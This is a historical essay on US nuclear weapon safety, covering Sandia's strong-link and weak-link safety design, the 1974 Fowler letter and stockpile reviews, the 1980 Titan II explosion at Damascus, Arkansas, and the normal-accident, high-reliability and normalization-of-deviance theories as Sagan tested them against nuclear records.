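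So the standard did not limit how many accidents the military could have. If twice as many bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed, the risk would double even though every weapon still met the standard. The limits also covered only malfunctions inside the weapon when no unplanned signals reached it from outside, and did not cover a crew member arming a bomb by mistake.

Walske presented the standards as a guide for writing the requirements of future weapons. He told the Atomic Energy Commission that, as he understood it, they would not add to development times or costs. That was optimistic, because laboratories could not test a design's compliance by crashing a million bombs. Engineers needed to be able to predict a weapon's behavior in an accident from its construction, but they had no weapon that allowed this.

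### Designing a weapon for a crash

A weapon is one-point safe if its high explosive can detonate at any single point without producing a significant nuclear yield. The older rule capped that yield at the equivalent of four pounds of TNT but did not specify how unlikely a larger yield had to be. Stevens recalls a case in which detonation at one particular point had about a one in a thousand chance of exceeding the cap. The designers defended the weapon by arguing that an accident would set off the explosive at exactly that point only about one time in a thousand, which made the combined chance one in a million. Stevens thought this showed a basic weakness in such calculations, because an error in either guess makes the result wrong by the same factor. The definition adopted in April 1968 removed the need to guess where a detonation would begin. It required that the chance of a yield above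 four pounds be no more than one in a million for every possible starting point.

One-point safety protects against a fire, a bullet or an impact that sets off the explosive unevenly. It does not help if the weapon's own circuits fire all the detonators together, as they nearly did at Goldsboro. It also does not stop the explosive from scattering plutonium, as happened at Palomares and Thule.

After Palomares, an Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed putting a mechanical safety device in the nuclear part of every bomb, if feasible. Jack Howard, a senior Sandia manager who had recently been the Pentagon's top official for atomic weapons, urged caution. In a March 1967 letter to Teller, he described the basic problem as making a weapon that its users could turn from "perfectly safe" to "perfectly reliable" with very little time and effort. Existing mechanical devices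 had already made some weapons less reliable. Howard also worried that a careless search for more safety could reduce it, for example by bringing new wiring into the warhead. He wrote that a coded switch could prevent accidents, unauthorized use or both, but he wanted careful study before anyone combined the two purposes. Unlocking a weapon for use, he believed, should not remove a protection against accidents.

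A plain 28-volt signal turned the arm/safe switch, and Bob Peurifoy, then a department manager at Sandia, had proposed replacing that signal with a unique one that stray current was unlikely to reproduce. Sandia set up a nuclear safety department under Stevens in July 1968. He challenged his staff of about half a dozen to find a way within two years to make weapons safer by orders of magnitude, or else go back to ordinary development work.

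The result has three parts. An exclusion region surrounds the parts needed to fire the detonators with a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. A strong link is a tough switch that provides the only electrical path through the barrier, and it lets power through only after receiving a particular pattern of pulses. A weak link is a component the weapon needs in order to fire, and heat destroys it at a lower temperature than the strong link can survive. In a fire, the weapon should therefore become permanently inoperable before the strong link or the barrier fails.

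Fire was a large part of the problem because heat can turn electrical insulation into char, which can conduct electricity. A burning circuit board may form connections that nobody designed, so engineers could not hope to list every way an ordinary circuit might fail. With the new arrangement, they had to predict the behavior of only a few parts, but they still had to be right about those, including which would fail first if the fire heated one side of the weapon more than the other. The links also don't protect against an unauthorized person who has the correct signal, and they do not stop the high explosive from going off.

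Sandia first tried to protect the explosive. Project Crescent, a design study from 1968 to 1970, put the parts of a bomb inside a very strong insulated case. The case would have made the bomb several inches wider and heavier, and Stevens doubted that the Air Force would want it. The laboratories turned to insensitive high explosive, which is bulkier but hardly affected by shock and heat. It greatly reduces the danger that a crash will cause an explosion that scatters plutonium, but a fierce fire can still spread some plutonium in smoke. It also cannot replace the links, because it is designed to detonate when the firing unit triggers it, even if the unit does so at the wrong time.

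### The Fowler letter

By about 1972, according to Stevens, the links had become Sandia's standard approach for new weapons. Engineers there had also begun to examine old weapons. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61 7 Bomb* describes that work, which began in 1970 and intensified in late 1973. The engineers started with weapons carried by aircraft because of their accident history and frequent incidents with their ready/safe switches, the type of switch that had prevented a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro.

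Peurifoy became director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the bombs and other air-delivered weapons were a high safety risk, and he proposed fitting the new safety system to four types of bomb. On 1 February 1974 a colleague presented the plan to Sandia's top managers. Two vice presidents opposed it and prevailed. They argued that rebuilding the bombs would suggest that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway, and that the money was better spent on research.

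The laboratory had found safety criticism awkward before. Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its California branch, had pointed out in a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that far more people at Sandia assessed the reliability of weapons than their safety. Managers recalled the memo and kept a single copy on file. Stevens thought the memo ignored Sandia's achievements and would have given its rivals something to use against it, though he admits that someone could call the recall suppressing dissent. Howard did bring Brumleve into Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety in 1968, and that review led to much of the work on accident conditions.

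Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took their case to Washington instead. A briefing in April 1974 for General Ernest Graves, who ran the military side of the Atomic Energy Commission, got no visible response, so they put their case on record. In the Fowler letter of 15 November 1974, Sandia asked the government to spend the next ten years retiring or rebuilding seven types of air-delivered weapon and replacing four more. In the meantime, Sandia wanted the secretary of defense to know the risk of keeping such weapons on aircraft ready for immediate take-off, and wanted to limit the practice to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

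Graves and Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's chief official for atomic weapons, came to Sandia, where Stan Spray, whose group had designed the new safety system, showed them weapon parts that tests and real accidents had burned or crushed. Stevens reports that both men reacted angrily. Cotter, a former Sandia manager, had ordered an earlier version of Brumleve's complaints withdrawn and told him to support them with specific cases, which Spray's display now provided. The visit soon prompted Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Brodie, who later became a historian, to move to make insensitive explosive mandatory for the B77, the only new weapon then in development.

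### "Do more studies"

In May 1975 the Pentagon and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the weapons work of the Atomic Energy Commission, agreed to review the whole stockpile. Stevens praises this review, which the agencies staffed with people chosen for technical skill, although he describes most of the official response to the Fowler letter as delay disguised as a demand for detailed studies. Working groups from the three services and the energy agency judged every weapon against the same definition of modern safety. They ranked the accidents each weapon could be involved in by severity and likelihood, so that the worst combinations would get attention first.

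The groups could not produce the number that Walske's standards called for. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Brodie's history, for some abnormal environments they could not predict the point at which a nuclear detonation became likely for any weapon. They could not even show by analysis "how 'unsafe' a weapon was".

A strict reading of that finding could have justified replacing the entire stockpile. Senior officials instead concluded that because no accidental detonation had occurred, it was acceptable to "do more studies" and let safety improve gradually as better weapons arrived. Brodie records that Sandia's experts found this "laissez-faire" attitude disturbing. In the engineers' view, a weapon that nobody could assess did not meet the standard, which required a risk below one in a million. A few dozen accidents without a nuclear explosion could not show that the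 risk was that low.

The officials' position was partly reasonable. Quick-reaction weapons existed to survive a surprise attack, and taking them off alert for years would have removed a risk of unknown size but weakened a defense that both governments and allies relied on. Factories rebuilding old bombs could not use the same capacity to make new ones, which would have the better safety system from the start. Cost was also a concern. The government canceled the B77 in December 1977 because it had become too expensive, and the Livermore laboratory blamed Sandia's safety system for pricing new weapons "out of the market". Stevens says later reviews blamed the bomb's many new technologies. The case for waiting was weakest on its timetable, because it depended on new weapons that might be canceled, as the B77 was.

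The energy agency acted faster on the weapons and materials it transported itself. A study group that worked from 1973 to 1977 found that aircraft crashes on take-off and landing contributed most to the danger of scattering plutonium, and it worked out which remedies would reduce that danger most. The agency stopped its air shipments, improved the fire insulation of its rail cars and bought specially protected trucks. Over the same period, a Pentagon study argued for loading more plutonium-bearing weapons onto each military transport aircraft, since fewer flights would mean fewer crashes and save about $18 million a year. Laboratory scientists replied that each crash could then do more harm, and the proposal was shelved. The agency controlled its own shipments and could pay for changes to them, but it could only recommend changes to weapons in military hands.

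Brodie retired from the Air Force, joined Sandia and in 1977 produced a plan that addressed the objections about capacity. It set out which weapons to retire, rebuild or replace, and when, within what the factories could already do. Sandia identified four weapons that needed attention on a "time urgent" basis because of the risk of a nuclear detonation: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile and the Genie, an air-to-air rocket.

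The plan reached the Pentagon in September 1978. By 20 March 1979 it had endorsed the goal in principle, but it preferred to replace weapons and would allow rebuilding only where that did not interfere with producing new ones. It accepted two of the proposed rebuilding programs, asked for more studies of ten other weapon systems and excluded 17. Stevens writes that the government eventually rebuilt three types of weapon and dealt with six others by changing how the military deployed them or retiring them early.

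### The four urgent weapons and the Drell panel

Brodie judged in a 1987 history that the stockpile was in a better position than before, but the same four weapons were still a concern ten years after Sandia called them urgent. The Genie and Nike-Hercules warheads left service during the 1980s and the B28 in the early 1990s.

The B53 lasted longest because the military found a new use for it. Nukestrat, a website on nuclear strategy, reports that the government halted the bomb's retirement in 1987 because it needed a weapon to destroy deeply buried targets. One planning document called for putting it on alert aircraft "as soon as possible", with bombers loaded and crews ready to take off within 15 minutes. Official guidance was not to load the bomb onto those aircraft until the Air Force had finished a safety review. The last B53 was dismantled in 2011.

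Doubts about the stockpile's safety became public in 1990. The directors of the weapons laboratories raised them at a hearing that February, and in May the *Washington Post* ran six articles on the subject. The government took the SRAM-A, a short-range missile with a nuclear warhead, off alert bombers. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists led by Sidney Drell to examine the arsenal, and they reported in December that the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads than experts had believed. The finding came partly from faster computers, which could now model in three dimensions how an explosion spreads through a warhead. Weapons that had seemed one-point safe in simpler calculations had to be re-examined 22 years after the standard was set.

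The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 critique by an anti-nuclear organization, argued that retirements and changes in handling had since resolved most of the Drell panel's concerns. It opposed spending more on upgrades because the same money would buy far more safety in other federal programs. It also claimed that no one was known to have been injured by a nuclear weapon in an accident, except possibly cleanup crews, which overlooks the six people hurt at Mars Bluff. The cost comparison is a reasonable challenge to engineers who always want another safeguard. But the value of an upgrade depends on the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident, which the reviewers of the 1970s had been unable to estimate for the older weapons.

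## 1980: the Titan II explosion at Damascus, Arkansas

In September 1980, eighteen months after the Pentagon agreed in principle to deal with its older weapons, a Titan II missile carrying a nuclear warhead exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas. An airman had dropped part of a wrench, which punctured a fuel tank. The explosion killed one man, injured 21 others and threw the warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate. It was a W53, a close relative of the B53 bomb that Sandia's engineers had listed as urgent.

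### A missile that stood loaded for years

The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Explosive era* reports that crews had to raise the first American intercontinental missiles out of their silos and fuel them before launch, which took about 20 minutes. The Titan II ran on liquids that could stay in its tanks, so a crew could launch it from inside the silo in less than a minute. But this meant that each missile held two dangerous liquids for years: a fuel called Aerozine 50 and an oxidizer, dinitrogen tetroxide, which supplies the oxygen the fuel needs to burn. Both are poisonous, and they ignite on contact with each other.

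The Air Force had 54 Titan II missiles, in groups of 18 around bases in Arizona, Arkansas and Kansas, and all were on alert by the end of 1963, according to the Titan Missile Museum's *Titan II History*. Each carried a warhead of about nine megatons, the largest the United States ever put on an intercontinental missile.

The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)* describes the program's worst accident, which happened near Searcy, Arkansas, on 9 August 1965. Contractors were strengthening a silo against Soviet attack while the missile stood beside them, full of fuel and oxidizer but without its warhead. A welder accidentally hit a hydraulic line with his welding rod, and the spraying fluid caught fire. The fire consumed the oxygen in the silo, and 53 of the 55 men there died. Workers crowded onto the only ladder, where two became wedged and blocked the men behind them,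 according to Time's *Disasters*.

The fire also cut off the silo's air conditioning. The oxidizer boils at about 70 degrees Fahrenheit, and by ten that night the silo had reached 80 degrees, warm enough to risk an explosion, before it began to cool. Investigators blamed human error but also cited poor ventilation, an elevator without its own power supply and the lack of other exits. The missile, serial number 62-0006, survived, and the Air Force later moved it to the silo near Damascus, where it exploded 15 years after the fire.

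The Searcy fire was the deadliest accident at a US nuclear weapons facility, but it is not among the Pentagon's 32 nuclear weapon accidents, presumably because the warhead was elsewhere. The official list has no entries between the spring of 1968 and September 1980. Yet the Air Force disclosed 125 accidents at Titan sites from 1975 to 1979, about one every two weeks, according to comments by the Center for Defense Information reproduced in The Broken Arrow Project's *September 19, 1980*. Many were probably minor, but in August 1978 escaping oxidizer killed two airmen and injured thirty others at Rock, Kansas. The missiles' seals were corroding with age, and leaks were becoming more frequent.

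The Damascus silo, Launch Complex 374-7, had leaked too. In January 1978 a cloud of oxidizer 3,000 feet long drifted across the nearby highway, and four people fell ill. *Countdown to Disaster*, an exhibit by the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, reports that in 1980 a group of airmen met civilian officials in secret because they feared for their lives and thought the Air Force was not taking the problem seriously. The missile exploded before the officials had acted on the warning.

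### The dropped socket

On 18 September a maintenance team came to Complex 374-7 for a routine check of the pressure in an oxidizer tank. Unrelated equipment faults delayed them, and two airmen began work on a platform high in the silo at about 6:30 in the evening, at the end of a 16-hour day. *Titan missile crisis* (Hartsell, 2006) reports this account from a talk by retired officers of the 308th Strategic Missile Wing, which ran the Arkansas missiles. One of the officers, Colonel Jimmie Gray, had been at the site that night.

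The rules had recently changed to require a torque wrench for this job, and the airmen had left it in their truck. According to Knight (2020), an article in the Air Force magazine *AMC Heritage*, they were already several flights of stairs underground when they noticed. One of them used a ratchet instead. Ken Grunewald, a former Titan II commander, told visitors to the site in 2015 that the ratchet had been serving as a doorstop in the silo.

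The socket, the heavy metal cup that fits over the bolt, came off the ratchet and hit the platform. A rubber flap was supposed to close the gap between the platform and the missile, but it had become too soft with age to stop the socket, which fell through. The socket dropped to the bottom of the silo, struck the mount that held up the missile, and bounced into the first-stage fuel tank, and fuel began pouring out.

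Accounts disagree about the socket's weight and how far it fell. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes the socket only as heavy and does not give the length of the fall. Gray put the weight at eight and three-quarter pounds and the fall at 70 feet. Others put the fall at 80 feet, and Time's *Nation*, published within days of the accident, described a three-pound tool. The department put the delay between the puncture and the explosion at about 8½ hours, which fits every reliable account. The Broken Arrow Project's copy of the same summary misprints this as "81 1/2 hours".

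Knight drew the lesson that workers can prevent disasters by following mandated guidance, which is partly right because the airmen did break a rule. But people who work on platforms drop things, and only a worn strip of rubber protected the tank from a dropped tool. Most of the physical changes Gray described afterwards dealt with that weakness. Workers got belts with cords for tying on their tools, and the wing renovated the platforms and laid cloth on them to make a dropped tool less likely to bounce.

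### Who decided, and from where

Alarms went off in the underground control center next to the silo. The four crew members watching over the missile had no checklist for a punctured fuel tank. The immediate fear was that the missile would collapse. As the fuel tank at the bottom emptied, it might buckle under the weight of the full oxidizer tank and everything else above it, which would bring the fuel and oxidizer together. Rising heat in the silo was also increasing the pressure in the oxidizer tank, and any spark could set off the fuel vapor filling the silo.

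At about eight o'clock the wing decided to evacuate the control center, and everyone was out by nine. The decision was defensible, since the explosion later wrecked the complex. But the tank pressure gauges were in the control center. "We lost all readings," Gray said. For the next several hours the people in charge tried to save the missile but could only guess at its condition, and much of the danger the airmen later faced came from trying to get those readings back.

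Schlosser, in *Command and Control*, his 2013 history, pieced the night together from eyewitnesses and the Air Force's accident report, which runs to more than a thousand pages and includes testimony from 92 witnesses. His note on sources, reproduced on a web page called *Titan II nuclear missile shut down*, shows how widely the people making decisions were scattered:

| Person | Role | Where he was |
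|---|---|---|
| General Lloyd Leavitt | Vice commander in chief of Strategic Air Command | Command's headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska |
| Colonel Ben Scallorn | Titan II expert with the Eighth Air Force | Eighth Air Force headquarters, Louisiana |
| Colonel John Moser | Head of the 308th Wing | Little Rock Air Force Base, about 40 miles away |
| Major Vincent Maes | Maintenance supervisor who advised Moser | Little Rock Air Force Base |
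| Colonel Gray | Head of the wing's missile maintenance squadron | Little Rock, then the silo |

Leavitt made many of the crucial decisions from more than 400 miles away. There were good reasons for central control. The missile carried one of the most powerful weapons in the arsenal, and a conference line let the best experts, who were at several different bases, talk to each other. A commander far from the danger may also be less tempted to send people in too soon. But waiting for headquarters is only worthwhile if the people there know something the people on site don't. Grunewald, who was in the command center near Omaha that night, called it "not a pretty sight" and recalled that the missile experts there had no checklist either.

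So headquarters was improvising too, with less information than the men at the gate. It is hard to say whether a local commander would have done better. By acting sooner, he might have got readings while there was less vapor in the silo, or he might have lost his men.

### The fan and the explosion

In the early hours of 19 September, Airmen Rex Hukle and Greg Devlin cut through the complex's security fence and broke open its locked outer door with a crowbar, but they could not open the heavy blast doors further in. Senior Airman David Livingston and Sergeant Jeff Kennedy went in next to measure the fuel vapor and got the highest reading their instruments could show, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*. Gray recalled that the vapor was so thick they couldn't see and had to back out.

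Someone then told the two men to switch on an exhaust fan. By Gray's account, there was "some controversy" afterwards about who gave that order, and Knight did not name anyone either. The missile exploded at about three o'clock, when the men had just come up to the surface and sat down on the concrete edge of the entrance.

The blast threw the silo's 740-ton door 200 feet into the air, and the door landed about 600 feet away. The blast also threw Kennedy 150 feet and broke his leg. Livingston lay in the rubble for some time before security police found him, and he died of his injuries that day. Hukle and Devlin were among the 21 people injured, some of whom were hurt during the rescue.

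The department's narrative attributes the explosion to fuel vapor igniting inside the silo but does not identify what ignited it. Gray believed the fan drew concentrated vapor into an equipment area full of electric pumps, where it caught fire, and that the flames then flashed back into the silo and burst the overheated oxidizer tank. This would explain why the explosion came within minutes of the order to start the fan, after the leak had gone on for more than eight hours. His explanation remains an inference, because the explosion destroyed much of the evidence that could have settled the question. The oxidizer tank might instead have burst from heat and pressure alone, or the missile might finally have collapsed.

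If Gray was right, the order to turn on the fan was reasonable but dangerous, because clearing the vapor would have made the silo safer but the fan first moved it past electrical machinery. Somebody who knew the layout might have seen the problem, though Gray did not claim that anyone had objected.

### Finding the warhead, and telling people about it

The warhead landed about 100 feet from the gate of the complex. According to other accounts it traveled 600 feet, which may be the distance from the silo. Gray said he found it within an hour of the explosion. According to the UALR exhibit, searchers found it several days later, but Gray was there, and he remembered that the press kept reporting the weapon as missing and that the rumor lasted for years.

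He also said that the warhead was cracked and that it "pegged out" his radiation scanner. A high reading close to the warhead does not show that any material escaped, because the core is itself radioactive. The Department of Defense reported that its teams recovered the warhead intact and that there was no contamination.

The Air Force told outsiders very little. It kept to its usual policy of neither confirming nor denying, and would not give even Vice President Walter Mondale a straight answer about the warhead. Officials did urge the 1,400 people living within five miles to leave. Reporters and television crews had parked about a dozen vehicles along the highway. Steve Taylor, a young police reporter, recalled that nobody had warned them an explosion was possible. The journalists had no gas masks, though the airmen around him did. After the blast, one airman took off his mask long enough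 to tell Taylor to get as far away as he could.

Secrecy also hindered the government's own specialists. *A Review of ARAC's Involvement in the Titan II Missile Accident* (Sullivan, 1980) describes the response at the Livermore laboratory in California, where Sullivan's group calculated how radioactive material would drift after an accident. Nobody called the laboratory until 5:15 a.m. Arkansas time, more than two hours after the explosion. The group produced its first computer model results at 1:30 p.m. and its last at 5 p.m., but it had no useful way to send them to the site because no one had given it a fax number there.

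The group could not say who was in danger because it did not know how much nuclear material was involved or whether the warhead's high explosive had gone off. Material released at ground level would have drifted southwest, while a cloud lifted by the fireball would have gone northeast, because the winds near the ground and higher up were blowing in opposite directions. An Air Force weather center had analyzed conditions at the site but sent its analysis to the Pentagon and not to Livermore. Although reporters had spent the night parked beside the site, the silo's exact location was classified, so people on ordinary phone lines had to break security rules or be vague. The first coordinates the group received were wrong.

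No radioactive material had escaped, so the delays did no harm. Sullivan still listed them as faults to fix, along with the outdated phone numbers in the alert manuals. A congressional inquiry recommended better communication with local officials and a change to the policy of neither confirming nor denying. *The Sleeping Giant* (Anthony, 2018), a thesis on the missiles in Arkansas and Kansas, argues that officials knew throughout the program that living near a silo was dangerous and refused to inform residents and workers properly.

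### How close was the warhead to detonating?

Military leaders explained that the warhead could detonate only if a safety switch in the control center had changed position. No one had touched the switch, because no one had meant to launch the missile. Grunewald told an audience in 2015 that the warhead "was never in danger of detonating". Knight also credited a safety feature.

According to the UALR exhibit, a safety engineer who had worked on the Titan II disagreed because he thought extreme heat or some other unpredictable condition could easily have overcome a single switch. Sandia's engineers had raised a similar objection about the switch at Goldsboro. The stockpile reviewers of the 1970s could not predict how older weapons would behave in some accidents, so no one could have proved the claim "never in danger."

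The warhead survived a violent explosion and a hard landing without a nuclear yield and without its high explosive going off. The accident is much weaker evidence of how the warhead would have held up in a fire, because the blast threw it clear of the burning silo. If the missile had collapsed and burned with the warhead still on top, the warhead would have been exposed to the heat that worried the engineer.

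The exhibit's claim that the explosion "almost destroyed" Arkansas errs in the other direction, by overstating how close the warhead came to detonating. A nine-megaton detonation would have killed thousands of people and spread fallout as far as Georgia, but the scale of that harm is not evidence that it nearly happened. Unlike the Goldsboro investigation, the public accounts of Damascus contain no evidence that the weapon had started to arm.

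### A reprimand, six medals and the end of the Titan II

In May 1981 the Air Force gave Airman's Medals for heroism to six men, including Kennedy, Hukle, Devlin and, posthumously, Livingston. It had earlier officially reprimanded Kennedy. The two decisions are consistent, since a man can break a rule and act bravely on the same night, but they would have given little guidance to the next sergeant who had to choose between his orders and his own judgment in a situation that no checklist covered.

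The congressional inquiry found the Titan II program essentially reliable, but the leaks remained, and a reliable missile can still endanger the people who maintain it. Gray more modestly concluded that the wing had learned never to compromise on training, and that no weapon system is totally safe, because people make errors.

Schlosser was harsher about two government reports that examined the Titan II in 1980, one in May, four months before the accident, and the other in December. He called both "much less reliable" than the accident report and thought they were worth reading partly for what they left out. The Air Force told him it no longer had a copy of the accident report, and he found one among a former congressman's papers at a university in Kansas. An organization that has lost its own report on such an accident will find it hard to teach the lessons to people who were not there.

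His book, subtitled *Nuclear Weapons, the Damascus Accident, and the Illusion of Safety*, alternates the story of that night with a history of other American weapon accidents. Unredacted took its message to be that nuclear weapons are never really safe, even though the safety measures have worked so far. This structure makes a strong case that Damascus was one of many accidents with similar causes, such as aging hardware, ignored warnings and secrecy, but a history of accidents leaves out the uneventful days. Gray made this complaint about his own talk, saying that the officers were "presenting our worst side" after 25 years in which thousands of people had done the work well. The 54 missiles were on alert for a total of roughly a thousand missile-years, and one of them exploded with its warhead aboard. Whether that is a good record depends on how likely such an explosion was to set off the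 warhead, and nobody knew that probability.

Replacing the Damascus complex would have cost about $225 million. The Air Force instead filled it with soil, gravel and broken concrete. A year after the explosion, President Reagan announced that he would retire the Titan II. The UALR exhibit attributes the decision to growing concern about the aging missiles, but Reagan had also promised to build new missiles faster, so safety was probably not his only reason. The Air Force took the remaining missiles out of service between 1982 and 1987. The silo near Searcy where 53 men had died in a fire had gone back on alert 13 months later, and it stayed in use until 18 February 1987.

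## 1984 to 2009: two theories of accidents and their test on nuclear records

After Damascus, Colonel Gray concluded that no weapon system is totally safe because people make errors. The sociologist Charles Perrow went further in 1984 and argued that some technologies will have disastrous accidents even when their operators do nothing unusual. Researchers who had watched aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers at work disagreed, because these organizations took risks every day and seldom had a serious accident. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the records of the US nuclear forces. He sided mostly with Perrow, but his evidence can be interpreted in more than one way.

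### Complexity and coupling

Perrow started from Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted in 1979. A small local fault became a crisis because the operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Perrow concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators," as quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, and he did not think better operators were the answer.

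Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), classified technologies by two properties. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define them roughly as follows:

- Interactive complexity: the parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, people can easily follow the effects of a failure.
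- Tight coupling: each part depends closely on many others, so a change in one quickly affects the rest. A loosely coupled system has slack, which gives people time to stop, wait or find a substitute for whatever failed.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Most manufacturing | Dams, rail transport |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research firms, mining | Nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |

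Normal accident theory is Perrow's thesis that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sometimes fail badly whatever their operators do. Complexity allows small failures to combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling spreads the effects before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called the result a system accident, as distinct from an accident in which parts fail in a sequence the designers anticipated. By "normal" he meant that system accidents result from how the system is built, and they may still be rare.

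Perrow thought that better management could not solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, the people nearest to a fault need the freedom to investigate and improvise, since nobody at headquarters can predict what they will find. In a tightly coupled system, there is no time for that, and an improvised repair can damage something elsewhere, so everyone has to follow drilled procedures and central orders. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so it needs both kinds of management at once.

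Technical remedies have a similar drawback. Engineers can loosen a system by adding spare equipment and safety devices, but every addition is another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Its builders had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that if a system of this kind could cause an extremely serious accident, society should not build it.

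The disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* all came after Perrow's book and, according to MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), gave it a lot of credibility. A list of disasters shows only that such accidents happen, so testing the theory would also require knowing how many comparable systems ran for years without one.

### Organizations that seldom fail

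High-reliability theory is the thesis that well-designed and well-led organizations can run hazardous technology with almost no serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick were its main developers. They and their colleagues studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. In a passage quoted by Understanding Society, Sagan says the theorists believed that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties", and did not naively assume that people behave rationally.

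The researchers found four conditions that these organizations shared:

1. Leaders give priority to both safety and performance, and people throughout the organization agree on those goals.
2. People and equipment are redundant. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and an officer called the air boss oversees them.
3. People on the spot have the authority to act, within a strong shared culture. The lowest-ranking seaman on a carrier can call off a landing.
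4. The organization learns as much as it can from accidents, incidents and near misses.

Weick answered Perrow's dilemma about management by proposing local authority within a strong culture. If training has given everyone the same priorities and assumptions, headquarters can let people on the spot decide and expect them to choose as it would have.

The field evidence is weaker than it looks. Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost every organization still in business would meet this standard, because most dangerous work could go wrong at any second. They add that aircraft carrier landings, the best-known example of high reliability, have a relatively high accident rate.

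The choice of organizations is a bigger problem. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that air traffic control is loosely coupled on purpose. Designers divided the sky into sectors that hardly affect each other, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The high reliability researchers also observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with few consequences. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organizations worked with "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. Perrow's theory was about systems in which nobody has that knowledge, so a good record in air traffic control does not contradict it.

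The seaman's authority is also limited to calling off a landing, and an aircraft that stays in the air over an empty sea is nearly always safe. Leveson and colleagues contrast this with a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on another runway. When a nuclear missile leaks fuel, nobody on the spot can order an equally simple and safe action.

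### Getting used to warning signs

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. A pair of rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying records of the decision to launch and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. Each time, they studied the damage, explained it and judged it acceptable, and each safe return made the next judgment easier. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of rule-breaking or warning signs because nothing bad has followed.

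Vaughan found that most of the people involved had followed their procedures and had not knowingly risked lives. That is a problem for high-reliability theory, because these engineers did examine their near misses but drew the wrong lesson. Redundancy also contributed to the accident. Leveson and colleagues explain that managers thought the second ring would hold if the first one failed in the cold, but the first ring's failure caused the second to fail.

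Vaughan's idea fits some of the nuclear record. In the 1970s senior officials decided to "do more studies" of the older weapons, partly because no accident had yet set one off. But the idea is easier to apply after an accident than before one. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and at any time NASA was flying with over 3,000 waivers for potential problems it had not fully resolved. Someone reading those waivers before a launch would have found thousands of tolerated deviations, with nothing to show which one would be fatal.

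### Sagan's test

Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), chose nuclear weapons because their safety record appeared to be excellent, which made them a hard case for Perrow's theory. The absence of an accidental detonation or an accidental war could not separate the two theories, since both allow for long periods without a disaster. Sagan therefore looked in formerly classified archives for near misses, and for what the military did after each one. He later summarized the two sides in his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. They differ on each condition:

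| Condition | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory, with Sagan's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who put safety first | They can align the whole organization | Units and individuals still pursue output, budgets and careers |
| Redundancy | Backups make a reliable whole from unreliable parts | Backups add complexity and hide common causes of failure |
| Strong culture | Discipline lets people act safely without orders | Loyalty encourages disdain for critics, and cover-ups |
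| Learning | Each mishap leads to a correction | Leaders blame operators, so operators stop reporting |

If high reliability theory was right, the archives should have shown few close calls, with prompt corrections after each. Sagan found many close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and little correction afterward.

Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had ten long-range missiles for test flights. When the crisis began, Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of them. The tenth, an Atlas, was already scheduled for a test flight that week, and nobody canceled it. Crews launched it over the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October without the knowledge of senior officials in Washington, according to a passage from Sagan's book in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). If Soviet intelligence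 had learned about the nine warheads, it might have mistaken the test for an attack. Two routine programs had combined in a way nobody had thought through, although nothing had broken and no one had disobeyed an order. Perrow described this kind of interaction. The danger may have been modest, because the Soviet Union had no early warning satellite to see the launch.

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers were rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group whose list of mishaps draws heavily on Sagan, the launch-enabling equipment and codes should have been stored separately. No armed guards were free to escort them, so the officers put everything in the silo, and one operator could then have launched an armed missile. Sagan adds that this seriously violated the safety rules, and that someone altered the evidence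 when investigators came after the crisis so that higher authorities would not find out.

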